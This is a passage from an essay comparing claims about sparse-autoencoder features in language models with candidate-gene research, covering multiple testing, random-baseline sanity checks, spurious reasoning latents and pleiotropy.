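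By this measure, only about 6% of the interpretable latents do badly, but the measure is probably generous. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the latents they sampled because they activated too rarely or stopped responding when the passages were shortened. The new passages also imitated each latent's examples, so a latent that responds only to espresso would score well even if its label were "coffee". Average scores also fell as dictionaries grew.

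Precision and recall depend on the label as well as the latent, so changing the label can improve both. Templeton and colleagues noticed a latent that activated on a misspelt variable name in a computer program. "Typo" would have been a poor label, because the latent did not activate on typos in English prose but did activate on other mistakes in code, such as dividing by zero. They chose "code error", but noted that they had not shown that the latent covers every kind of error. Kendler's last criterion, that the trait should be a good description of what the gene does, guards against the same mistake in genetics.

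Precision and recall describe only what activates a latent. Steering and ablation test its effect on the model's output. Steering shows whether adding the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and ablation shows whether the behaviour depends on the latent when the model runs normally. Barez and colleagues recommend testing both and checking that the effect matches the concept. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment tested only steering, under conditions that never occur without intervention. Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to push latents outside their normal range to get interesting results.

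It is harder to show that the network itself uses a latent to represent a concept. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that any model that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, and that a quantity can correlate with the bridge without representing it. Drawing on recent philosophical work, they propose two further conditions. The latent must play a causal role in the model's reliable behaviour concerning the bridge, and the model must exploit it in a way that explains why the model succeeds at its tasks. They argue that the steering experiment shows the model exploiting the latent. This seems too generous, because a model that describes its physical form by saying "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" has not succeeded at the task.

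A less famous experiment by Templeton and colleagues is better evidence. They gave Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played (Sacramento) and ablated each active latent in turn. The five latents whose ablation had the most effect were labelled "Kobe Bryant", "California", "Capitals", "Los Angeles" and "Los Angeles Lakers". When the sentence was about the team's biggest rival instead, ablating the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. In this experiment the latents were at their normal strength, and they helped to produce a correct answer to which their concepts were clearly relevant.

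The experiment also showed that how strongly a latent activates is a poor guide to how much it matters. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and just three of the ten most active latents were among the ten that mattered most. But the team called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the example does not show that the network has only one representation of California. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures involved in refusal.

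### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" makes these claims harder to distinguish. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) notes that researchers sometimes use it for a component of the network, such as a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. When someone writes "coffee" on a shopping list, the ink is the vehicle and coffee is the content.

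Recent papers use "feature" both for a property of the input and for something inside the network. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a property of the input that the model encodes. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines it similarly and calls the direction a "feature vector" to distinguish the two. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists only things inside the network as features, including neurons, directions and dictionary entries. Templeton and colleagues use the word for both the concepts that a network represents and the units of their SAE.

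Templeton and colleagues found no latents for some London boroughs, and inferred that Sonnet contains many more features than they had identified. This is clearly true if "features" means contents, since Sonnet could name every borough. But the missing boroughs may not have vehicles of their own for a larger dictionary to find, because Sonnet might pick out a borough by combining several broader directions. The team recognised this possibility, noting that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

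Moss found a similar ambiguity in the word "gene". Williams and colleagues do not discuss genes, but the two distinctions partly match. People identify a Gene-P by the trait it predicts, whatever the DNA involved, just as they identify "the coffee feature" by its content, whatever direction carries it. A Gene-D is a particular sequence whose effects on traits are undetermined; similarly, an unlabeled latent is a particular direction whose content is undetermined. Confusing the two senses leads to similar mistakes in both fields. Someone who sees the label "deception" may attribute to the direction everything the word implies, much as people imagined that the BRCA1 gene must contain instructions about breasts.

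The distinction between Gene-P and Gene-D only partly matches the one between content and vehicle. Gene-P and Gene-D both pick out something in the organism, whereas content, such as a bridge, is usually outside the network. A vehicle also represents something by definition, while a stretch of DNA can affect height without representing it. A researcher who says that a latent represents coffee is therefore claiming more than a geneticist who calls a variant a gene for height.

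The extra claim raises the question of whether a latent can be mistaken, which geneticists don't face about genes. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge latent activates on a different bridge. If its content is whatever it correlates with, the label is too narrow. But Beckmann and Queloz describe another theory, in which training gives internal states functions by selecting them for their effects. If the latent's function is to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, the label is right and the network has made an error. Low precision alone can't show whether the label is too narrow or the network has made an error.

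### The strong claim about features

By November 2026 the claims had become more cautious. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition of a network's activations, not as its true features, and warn that many latents may be illusory or have no causal role. They consider the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts as directions, well supported, but report substantial evidence against the strong version, that networks represent all concepts this way.

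Research priorities have also changed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main goal had long been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate misbehaviour by current models, so the change is not a retraction of the earlier findings.

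In the terms already used for genes, the strong claim about a latent has these five premises. Proponents have asserted only some of them.

1. The unit exists. The latent matches a real part of the network, whatever method someone used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, comes close to asserting this when it defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations and compares them to cells. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though the similar latents in their second model suggested to them that features exist beyond individual models. Williams and colleagues criticise the field for assuming that each network has one true decomposition. The criticism applies to the review more than to Bricken and colleagues.

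2. The unit has one main concept. The latent responds to that concept, and changing the latent changes little else. Anthropic's researchers asserted something like this for selected latents. For latents in general they claimed only an improvement on neurons, and Bricken and colleagues suspected that some polysemanticity remained at low activations. Showing that steering has the expected effect also doesn't rule out side effects.

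3. The concept has one main unit. No large number of other latents represents it to a similar degree. Neither Anthropic paper asserts this, and both contain evidence against it. Several latents share the work of representing Arabic script, and one of the 2023 dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Templeton and colleagues suspected that Sonnet has many features for different kinds of code error. Readers may still pick up the premise from a phrase like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", but a critic who refutes it has refuted something that the papers did not claim.

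4. The label and the effect hold across circumstances, including inputs unlike those used to find the latent. Bricken and colleagues treated this as a requirement for a good label, which should make sense on varied and even artificial text. Templeton and colleagues said that interpretability could give confidence in a model's safety only if its findings held on unfamiliar inputs. They took the response to images as a positive sign, so for them the premise was a hope with some early support.

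5. The evidence identifies the right unit. The label isn't due to chance, or to a pattern in the text that the network never uses. Proponents do assert this premise, at least for the latents they studied closely, and they tested it. An SAE learns from activations alone, without information about their effects on the output, so Bricken and colleagues could use those effects as a separate check on their labels. They also shuffled their model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained another SAE on the result. Many of the new latents responded to single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the others. They concluded that the original latents reflected something the model had learned, beyond the patterns in the text itself.

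## How false gene findings were exposed, and whether feature findings share the fault

The fifth premise is that the evidence identifies the right unit. This is easy to take for granted, because anyone who links a gene to a trait or a label to a latent has looked at some evidence. Psychiatric geneticists took it for granted for about twenty years, while they chose variants whose biology seemed relevant and published thousands of candidate gene studies of depression and related traits. Hardly any of the links they reported turned out to be real.

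### The serotonin transporter and depression

The most popular candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells. Common antidepressants block this protein, so the gene was an obvious one to study. A stretch of DNA that regulates the gene comes in a short and a long version, and cells with the short version make less of the protein. Early studies of whether the short version leads to depression gave conflicting results.

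Caspi, Sugden and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of life stress on depression*, proposed that the short version matters only to people under stress. They analysed 847 people of European descent at the age of 26, from a study that had followed 1,037 children in Dunedin, New Zealand, from the age of three. For each person they counted stressful events since the age of 21, such as trouble with work, money or relationships, and asked about depression in the past year. The variant made no difference on its own, but among people with four or more stressful events, 33% of those with at least one short copy had been depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long copies.

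Caspi and colleagues checked this result in several ways. Questionnaires filled in by friends and relatives showed the same pattern. Stressful events that came after a depression did not interact with the variant, as expected if stress was the cause. Experiments on mice and monkeys, and brain scans of people, also seemed to fit. Yet only 29 people had both two long copies and four or more stressful events, so the 17% represents about five cases of depression. The p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the variant and stress did not interact, was 0.02 for symptoms and 0.056 for diagnosed depression. Caspi and colleagues thought clinical uses should not be discussed until the finding had been replicated.

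Other researchers had cited the paper more than 8,000 times by 2018, but attempts to replicate it gave mixed results. *Candidate and non-candidate genes in behavior genetics* (Flint and Munafò, 2013) describes three pooled analyses, two of which found no interaction. The third found one, but it included a wider range of stresses and outcomes than Caspi's team had envisaged. Another group repeated the original design with 1,265 children born in the same part of New Zealand. They tested 13 measures of stress against four outcomes, and five of the 52 tests were significant at 0.05, where chance alone would give two or three. In all five, people with more short copies were *less* sensitive to stress.

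Some defenders could explain results that didn't fit their hypothesis. A letter in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, *Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research*, argues that many supposed risk variants are really plasticity variants, whose carriers respond more strongly to both good and bad surroundings. That may be true of some variants, but this reinterpretation also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because more patterns now count in its favour.

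In 2019 a team of geneticists tested the approach on 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. They registered their main analysis before running it. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on the measure of depression. For 16 of the genes, most of the research had focused on a single variant. The team tested each of these variants against up to eight measures of depression, and looked for interactions with childhood abuse, later trauma and poverty. Only one variant had a detectable effect of its own, and each copy changed a score for current symptoms by less than 2%. No interaction was significant at a p-value threshold of about 0.003, which was lenient because it corrected for testing 16 variants but not for testing each one in many ways. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other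 genes.

Candidate gene researchers had argued that large studies miss real effects because they measure depression and stress crudely. The 2019 team simulated an extreme case in which half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports were random. Even then, samples as large as theirs would almost certainly have revealed any effect big enough for the earlier, smaller studies to detect. The real data also clearly showed that childhood trauma raises the odds of depression, by a factor of about 1.66. The serotonin variant changed that factor by about 1%, well within the range of chance.

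The team also checked whether their method could detect a real genetic effect. They tested the 16 strongest variants from an earlier GWAS of depression in separate data. Three passed the threshold for diagnosed depression, about as many as expected for such small effects. None of the famous candidates passed for the same diagnosis.

### Why so many findings were false

How far to trust a significant result depends on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, as well as on the p-value. Suppose that one candidate variant in 1,000 really affects a trait, that a study has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect (its statistical power), and that researchers accept any p-value below 0.05. The share of their positive findings that are true is then:

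share = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × threshold)

share = (0.001 × 0.2) / (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.4%

Of 100,000 such tests, 100 concern real effects, and the studies detect 20 of them. The other 99,900 tests produce 4,995 false positives. The prior of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and candidate gene researchers believed their biological knowledge gave them much better odds. But even at 1 in 20, only 17% of the positive findings would be true. The 2019 result suggests that the biology of the time had hardly improved the odds.

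Statistical power was low because depression is influenced by a great many variants, each with a tiny effect. The strongest variant in that GWAS has an odds ratio of 1.044, and an 80% chance of detecting it at a significance threshold of 0.05 would require about 34,100 people, half of them depressed. Duncan and Keller reviewed 103 studies of interactions between candidate genes and the environment, published between 2000 and 2009, and found a median sample of 345 people. Interactions usually take even more people to detect than direct effects do.

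Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. By the same arithmetic that gives 34,100, a study of 345 people would detect the variant with the odds ratio of 1.044 about 6% of the time, barely more often than the 5% expected of a variant that does nothing. For the result to be significant, the sample would have to show, by luck, an odds ratio of at least 1.35 or at most 0.74. Every significant estimate would therefore be far too large, and about one in five would point in the wrong direction. Flint and Munafò give the example of a 2002 brain-imaging study that scanned 28 people and linked the serotonin variant to activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. For the result to be as significant as reported, the variant would have to explain about 28% of the differences between people, whereas common variants typically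 explain less than 1%.

Journals made matters worse by preferring positive results. In Duncan and Keller's review, 96% of novel findings were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate earlier ones, and the replications that found nothing had larger samples than those that succeeded. Flint and Munafò calculated that, given the average effect and sample sizes in studies of the serotonin variant and the amygdala, about 5.5 of the studies should have found a significant result, but 11 did.

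Researchers also had many ways to analyse the same data. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a systematic review, lists examples such as multiple outcomes, different ways of coding the variants, and subgroups. Fourteen independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 are more likely than not to produce at least one false positive. Replications were also often less independent than they looked. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment?*, a review of 315 papers on gene–environment interactions, found that 219 used samples that also appeared in other reports.

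Population stratification is a different kind of error, because it can produce an association that is real and will replicate. A study might include 1,000 people from each of two populations. In population A, 80% of people carry a variant and 10% are depressed; in population B, 20% carry it and 20% are depressed. The variant has no effect in either population. But in the combined sample, 12% of carriers are depressed (120 out of 1,000), compared with 18% of non-carriers (180 out of 1,000). The variant seems to protect against depression because most carriers come from population A, where depression is less common. A larger sample with the same mixture would make the false conclusion look more certain. Caspi and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting their analysis to people of European descent.

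### What geneticists changed

The GWAS threshold of 5 in 100 million allows for the number of tests. A genome contains roughly a million common variants that vary independently of one another, so geneticists divide the usual 0.05 by a million:

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

In the example with a prior of 1 in 1,000, 100,000 tests at this threshold would produce 0.005 false positives on average. If the studies still had a power of 20%, they would detect 20 real effects, and nearly every finding would be true. But keeping the power up at a stricter threshold requires larger samples. For an 80% chance of detecting the depression variant, researchers need about 170,000 people, roughly five times as many as at the looser threshold. No single group could recruit so many, so research groups pooled their samples. The GWAS that found the variant combined 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without.

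Many journals began to require that findings be replicated in new people, which helps with both chance and the winner's curse. Researchers follow up a variant because its effect looked large, so the first estimate tends to be too high, while a fresh sample gives a fair one. Replication in another *small* sample does much less. In the example, a second round of equally weak studies would confirm four of the 20 true findings and about 250 of the 4,995 false ones. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan beforehand, stops them from choosing among outcomes and subgroups after seeing the results. To control for ancestry, geneticists compare relatives, or use variants from across the genome to estimate each person's ancestry and adjust for it. Buxbaum, Baron-Cohen and Devlin (2010), in *Genetics in psychiatry*, recommend using most of these measures together, since none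 corrects every error.

Some candidate-gene findings held up. Buxbaum and colleagues cite a survey of 166 associations across medicine that researchers had studied at least three times. Only six replicated consistently, but one of them was the link between the gene *APOE* and Alzheimer's disease. Pjevac, Bon and Dolžan (2026), in *Repositioning candidate gene approaches in the post-GWAS era*, point to genes for enzymes that break down drugs. Variants in two of these genes, *CYP2D6* and *CYP2C19*, help to predict how patients will respond to antidepressants. The effects are large and the causal chain is short, as Kendler's criteria require. Early studies of these genes also gave inconsistent results, and doctors got guidelines for using the variants only after researchers had confirmed the effects in large groups of patients.

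### Searching a million latents

The same arithmetic applies to searching for the latent that stands for a concept. Suppose a researcher looks for a sarcasm latent in a dictionary of a million by comparing each latent's activations on sarcastic and sincere passages. At a threshold of 0.001, about 1,000 latents will pass by chance even if none has anything to do with sarcasm. Correcting 0.05 for a million tests gives 5 × 10⁻⁸, the threshold geneticists use. The winner's curse will also inflate the top latent's score, because that score depends partly on which passages happened to be in the sample.

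These problems are much easier to solve for latents than for genes. A researcher can run another 10,000 passages through the network the same afternoon. If she retests the 1,000 chance hits at 0.001, about one will pass, and a third round will probably eliminate it. Candidate gene researchers had to recruit and interview people for every new sample, and in Dunedin they had to wait for the participants to grow up. A network researcher can also repeat an experiment on the identical network, change one word of the input, or ablate the latent, none of which a geneticist can do with people.

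Testing a supposed sarcasm latent on more passages will not help if the sarcastic passages come from social media and the sincere ones from encyclopaedias. A latent for informal spelling would then pass every test for sarcasm at any threshold. Gene studies have the same problem with population stratification, where the association is real but the explanation is wrong. The most direct evidence that feature findings have this fault comes from work on reasoning.

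### Latents for reasoning

Several groups have reported latents for reasoning in language models. They usually compare ordinary text with text in which a model works through a problem, and pick the latents whose activations differ most. But reasoning text also uses words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore" more often, so a latent that responds only to those words would be picked too.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, first show why an SAE might pick out such words. They treat the activation on a piece of reasoning as the sum of a constant cue (say, the word "wait") and a part that varies between pieces of reasoning and is spread over many dimensions. Suppose the cue has a size of 1 along one direction, while the varying part has the same total size but is spread over 100 directions, at about 0.1 in each. A sparsity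 penalty with λ = 0.4 lowers every latent's output by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero. The latent for the cue drops from 1 to 0.8. About 95 of the other 100 latents output zero, and together the 100 keep only about 1% of the varying part's squared size. The dictionary keeps the word that goes with reasoning and loses nearly everything else, even though its directions are exactly right. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this simplified model doesn't follow how an SAE is actually trained.

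They then tested real latents in 22 configurations of model, layer and set of reasoning texts. In each, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, found the words that activated each latent most strongly, and inserted a few of those words into passages without reasoning. This raised the activations of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the configuration.

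Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples for the remaining latents. For each latent, the model proposed what was activating it, then wrote passages without reasoning that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds, with the latent's actual activations as feedback. The researchers examined 248 latents this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

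The 45% to 90% range includes some weak effects. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each latent by the strongest effect, a procedure that tends to find sensitivity to words. The range for large effects alone is 23% to 66% in their main configurations. They also cut their texts into 64-token pieces, which leaves little room for an argument with several steps. The adversary might also defeat good latents. Running it on the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues documented would show how often it does.

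Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by comparing activations. A network might still represent reasoning across many latents, or in a form that no direction captures. A latent that responds to particular words can also be useful. Other researchers have found that steering with supposed reasoning latents makes a model reason at greater length, perhaps because it says "wait" more often. Calling a latent for "wait" a reasoning latent is a mistake, but the latent is still a real finding about the network, just as a variant that is more common in one population is a real finding about that population.

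### Dictionaries with random parts

If a dictionary that has learned almost nothing earns the same scores as a trained one, the scores cannot show that the trained one found anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built such dictionaries. (Galichin had himself reported reasoning latents a year earlier, and Ma's team included his SAE in their tests.)

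They began with artificial data, where they knew the true features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the reconstructions captured about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of the four SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common features. The fourth, a top-k SAE, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents match real features.

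Nobody knows the right answer for real networks, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns. In the second, the decoder's directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). In the third, the encoder's weights stay random, so chance determines what each latent responds to, apart from its threshold. They trained every version on 500 million tokens. The table gives the results for one type of SAE with 73,728 latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

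| Version | Variance captured | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The third column shows how accurately the best single latent for a concept, such as the language of a text, separates examples from non-examples; guessing would score 0.5. For the last column, researchers swap latent values between, for example, Paris and Tokyo. The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model label 200 latents from each version and tested the labels on new passages. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the one with its decoder kept near random scored 0.88.

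Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the handicapped versions match the trained SAE, but their main comparison uses the best of the three versions for each test, and no single version does well on every test. They repeated the comparison for other layers, models and SAE types, with three training runs each. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on detecting concepts, and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs, as with the small samples in candidate gene studies, a difference that is not significant may still be real.

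The handicaps also leave more room for learning than "random" implies. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, so each latent can move a long way towards a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.3. The concept-detection score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so this freedom explains only part of the result.

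The encoder determines which inputs activate a latent, and labels usually describe those inputs. The encoder can still learn in the version with a random decoder, so the version with a random encoder is the fairer test of the labels. The labels were worse in that version, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7. Still, a sizeable minority of latents had convincing labels even though chance had largely determined which inputs activated them.

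Korznikov and colleagues suggest an explanation that resembles the multiple-testing problem. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Chance findings in candidate gene studies depended on which people happened to be in the sample, so a new sample exposed them. A latent's chance match depends instead on where its direction happens to point, so it will persist however much new text a researcher collects. Only a comparison with random directions can show how good a match to expect by chance.

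### Dictionaries for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the network instead and trained the SAEs normally. They used the Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained network with its state before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they fed the trained network random noise in place of words, giving the same word a different set of numbers each time it appeared.

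They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model write a label for each. The language model then had to use the label to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. A network that has learned nothing can therefore yield latents with accurate labels.

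Text already consists of sparse, meaningful units, namely words, and even a random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can recover the word from those numbers. The label "coffee" would then correctly describe what activates the latent, but the concept would come from the text and not from anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this when they measured how widely each latent's activations spread over different tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, whereas in randomised networks most latents responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer.

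Defenders of SAEs accept the result but dispute how much follows from it. A forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, relays a reply from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers that the finding is valid but partly due to the automatic labelling method. This is plausible, because a latent that responds to a single word is easy to label and will score highly on a test that rewards predictability. Heap and colleagues also report contrary evidence. Bricken and colleagues' scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and in Pythia the gap was wider for small models than for large ones. In chess-playing networks, other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because useful chess concepts, unlike words,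 are not already present as sparse units in the input.

Both teams criticize the scores. Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that their results are not a verdict against SAEs, and Heap and colleagues think that some latents clearly reflect learned computation. The scores may be too blunt to separate good dictionaries from bad ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of SAE tests and found that two should not be used at all, and that the others vary more than researchers had assumed when repeated on the same SAE. If the scores are too blunt, near-equal scores do not show that a trained dictionary is as bad as a random one, but researchers also can't cite a high score as evidence that a dictionary has found real features.

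The baselines take little compute to run. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE, and Ma and colleagues needed about three hours for each configuration, including the adversary. The comparable correction in genetics took a generation and hundreds of thousands of volunteers.

### Reporting the failures

Publication bias can persist even when data are easy to obtain, since researchers still choose which latents to show. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, documented the problem in a related field, machine learning for genomics. They used a language model to extract details from 3,575 papers that interpreted genomic models, and checked a sample by hand. In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one interpretation method. Most papers presented one to three cases in which the interpretation matched known biology, typically without reporting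 how many other cases the researchers had examined or whether any had failed. When Zhou and colleagues applied five methods to the same predictions, the results often differed on which parts of the DNA mattered. They propose standards modelled on those for clinical trials, in which researchers must report harmful outcomes as well as successes.

No comparable count appears to exist for papers on feature dictionaries, so nobody can say how far the published latents differ from typical ones. Bricken and colleagues partly addressed this by scoring a wider sample blind. A researcher looking for a sarcasm latent could go further with little extra work. She could write down the label and the test in advance, then collect the test passages from different sources. She could also run the same search on a dictionary with a random encoder and publish the results for every latent she tried.

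## One unit with many effects: pleiotropy

The second premise of the strong claim is that a unit has one main effect. Mendel had evidence against this. His peas with brown seed coats also had violet flowers and spots where the leaves join the stem, while those with white seed coats had white flowers and no spots. He concluded that one hereditary factor controlled all three traits. The German geneticist Ludwig Plate named this pleiotropy in 1910, according to *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023). A gene or variant is pleiotropic if it affects more than one trait.

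Even the mutations behind the two diseases that did most to encourage the search for single genes have more than one effect. The mutations that cause cystic fibrosis also make men infertile. Zhang cites evidence that the Huntington's mutation also increases fertility, although the disease seemed to meet Kendler's standard of specificity perfectly. Since the symptoms usually appear after people have had their children, increased fertility would help to explain why natural selection has not removed the mutation.

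### Separate routes, causal chains and false appearances

In horizontal pleiotropy, a variant affects two traits by separate routes. The human gene *CRYAB*, for example, is active in both the eye and the heart, where its protein has apparently unrelated functions. Mutations that cut the protein short can cause cataracts and heart muscle disease, and neither condition leads to the other.

In vertical pleiotropy, a variant affects one trait, which then affects another. The sickle-cell mutation makes haemoglobin molecules clump when they lose oxygen. The clumps bend red blood cells into a sickle shape, the bent cells block small blood vessels, and organs beyond the blockage get too little blood. A drug that prevented the clumping would also prevent the later effects, whereas treating a *CRYAB* patient's cataracts does not help the heart.

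Zhang explains how to tell vertical from horizontal pleiotropy, using a mutation that raises the risk of high blood pressure and also shortens life. If carriers live as long as non-carriers with similar blood pressure, the effect on lifespan runs entirely through blood pressure, and the pleiotropy is vertical. If matching for blood pressure leaves the difference in lifespan unchanged, the mutation shortens life by another route, and the pleiotropy is horizontal. If the difference shrinks but remains, both kinds are present. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* (2020) describes a cleaner version of this comparison in yeast. Genetically identical cells show which traits vary together for non-genetic reasons, and cells with different variants show where a variant changes that relationship. The experiment found ample evidence of both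 kinds of pleiotropy.

Some pleiotropy is only apparent. *PolarMorphism enables discovery of shared genetic variants across multiple traits* describes one way this happens. A SNP may lie close to two others, one of which affects height and the other blood pressure. People tend to inherit all three together, so the SNP is associated with both traits even though it affects neither. *Leveraging pleiotropy for the improved treatment of psychiatric disorders* gives misclassified conditions as another cause. Suppose a variant raises the risk of bipolar disorder alone. If some patients diagnosed with depression actually have bipolar disorder, the variant will be more common in the depression group too, and researchers will think it affects both conditions.

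### How many traits a gene affects

In 2019 Watanabe and colleagues surveyed pleiotropy across more than 4,000 GWASs. According to Xu, Yang and Pei (2022), in *Genetic Pleiotropy in Complex Traits and Diseases*, the survey found 63% of genes and 31% of SNPs to be pleiotropic. The best-powered part of the survey covered 558 traits, each studied in more than 50,000 people. Among genes associated with at least one of these traits, the median gene was associated with five (0.9%). Two genes, *TNXB* and *ATF6B*, were each associated with 123. Pleiotropy is therefore common, but most genes have detectable effects on only a small fraction of traits. Some of this pleiotropy will be only apparent, because a GWAS can't always separate neighbouring variants.

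Experiments that disable genes avoid that problem, and Zhang reports a similar pattern in them. In the table, the human figures come from GWASs and the others from these experiments.

| Unit | Traits examined | Median number affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human SNPs | 558 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Human genes | 558 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Mouse genes | 308 | 6 | 2% |
| Yeast genes (cell shape) | 279 | 7 | 2.5% |
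| Worm genes (early embryo) | 44 | 4 | 9% |

Zhang takes these figures as evidence against universal pleiotropy, the assumption in much of theoretical genetics that every gene affects every trait. He favours a modular picture, in which a set of genes mostly affects its own set of related traits. The links between genes and traits cluster in this way far more than they would if they were rewired at random, keeping the number of links for each gene and each trait the same. *The human brain's network architecture is genetically encoded by modular pleiotropy* (Bertolero, Blevins and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern for brain connections. The sets of genes that accounted for the wiring within each of the brain's networks were mostly separate, but they mixed at the hubs that connect the networks.

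The low counts may be due in good part to how researchers count. *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (2012) analyses models in which every gene affects every trait by varying amounts, and finds that conclusions about restricted pleiotropy depend heavily on the significance threshold. For example, suppose a gene affects all 100 traits in a study, and its effects follow a bell curve whose spread equals the typical measurement error. At a threshold of 0.05, about 17 of the effects will be significant. At 0.001, only about two will, so the gene will seem to affect just 2% of the traits.

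Paaby and Rockman (2013), in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, raise further objections. The yeast counts leave out 1,105 genes that the cell can't live without. A dead cell differs from a living one in every trait, so including these genes adds a second peak at the other end of the distribution, where genes affect every trait. The worm genes in the embryo study are all lethal when suppressed, so by the same reasoning each affects every adult trait. From the worm data, one team counted 4.6 defects per gene and called pleiotropy low, while another counted seven and called it extensive.

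Paaby and Rockman also distinguish two hypotheses that are both called "universal pleiotropy". The strong version is that every mutation affects every trait, if only because all genes draw on the cell's shared supply of molecular machinery. They accept that this may be true but unimportant. The weak version, which they attribute to the geneticist Sewall Wright, is that a mutation usually affects many traits. Zhang objects that universal pleiotropy can't be refuted, since its defenders can always say that a missing effect was too small to detect. This objection works against the strong version, but the weak version makes predictions about effect sizes that data can contradict.

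Effect sizes are also more directly relevant to the second premise than counts are. For most yeast genes, the effects of deleting the gene on the 279 measures of cell shape form a bell curve centred near zero. The curve is wider for some genes than for others, and Zhang suggests using its width as a measure of pleiotropy that depends less on the sensitivity of the instruments. No single effect in a bell curve stands far above the rest, so these genes have no main effect on cell shape, however many of their effects pass a threshold.

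Such overlap needs no special explanation. If each of 500 traits depended on a random 1% of variants, the average variant would affect five traits. *HOPS* (2019) finds no more horizontal pleiotropy across 372 UK Biobank traits than expected from the number of variants that affect each trait.

### Inferring causes from variants

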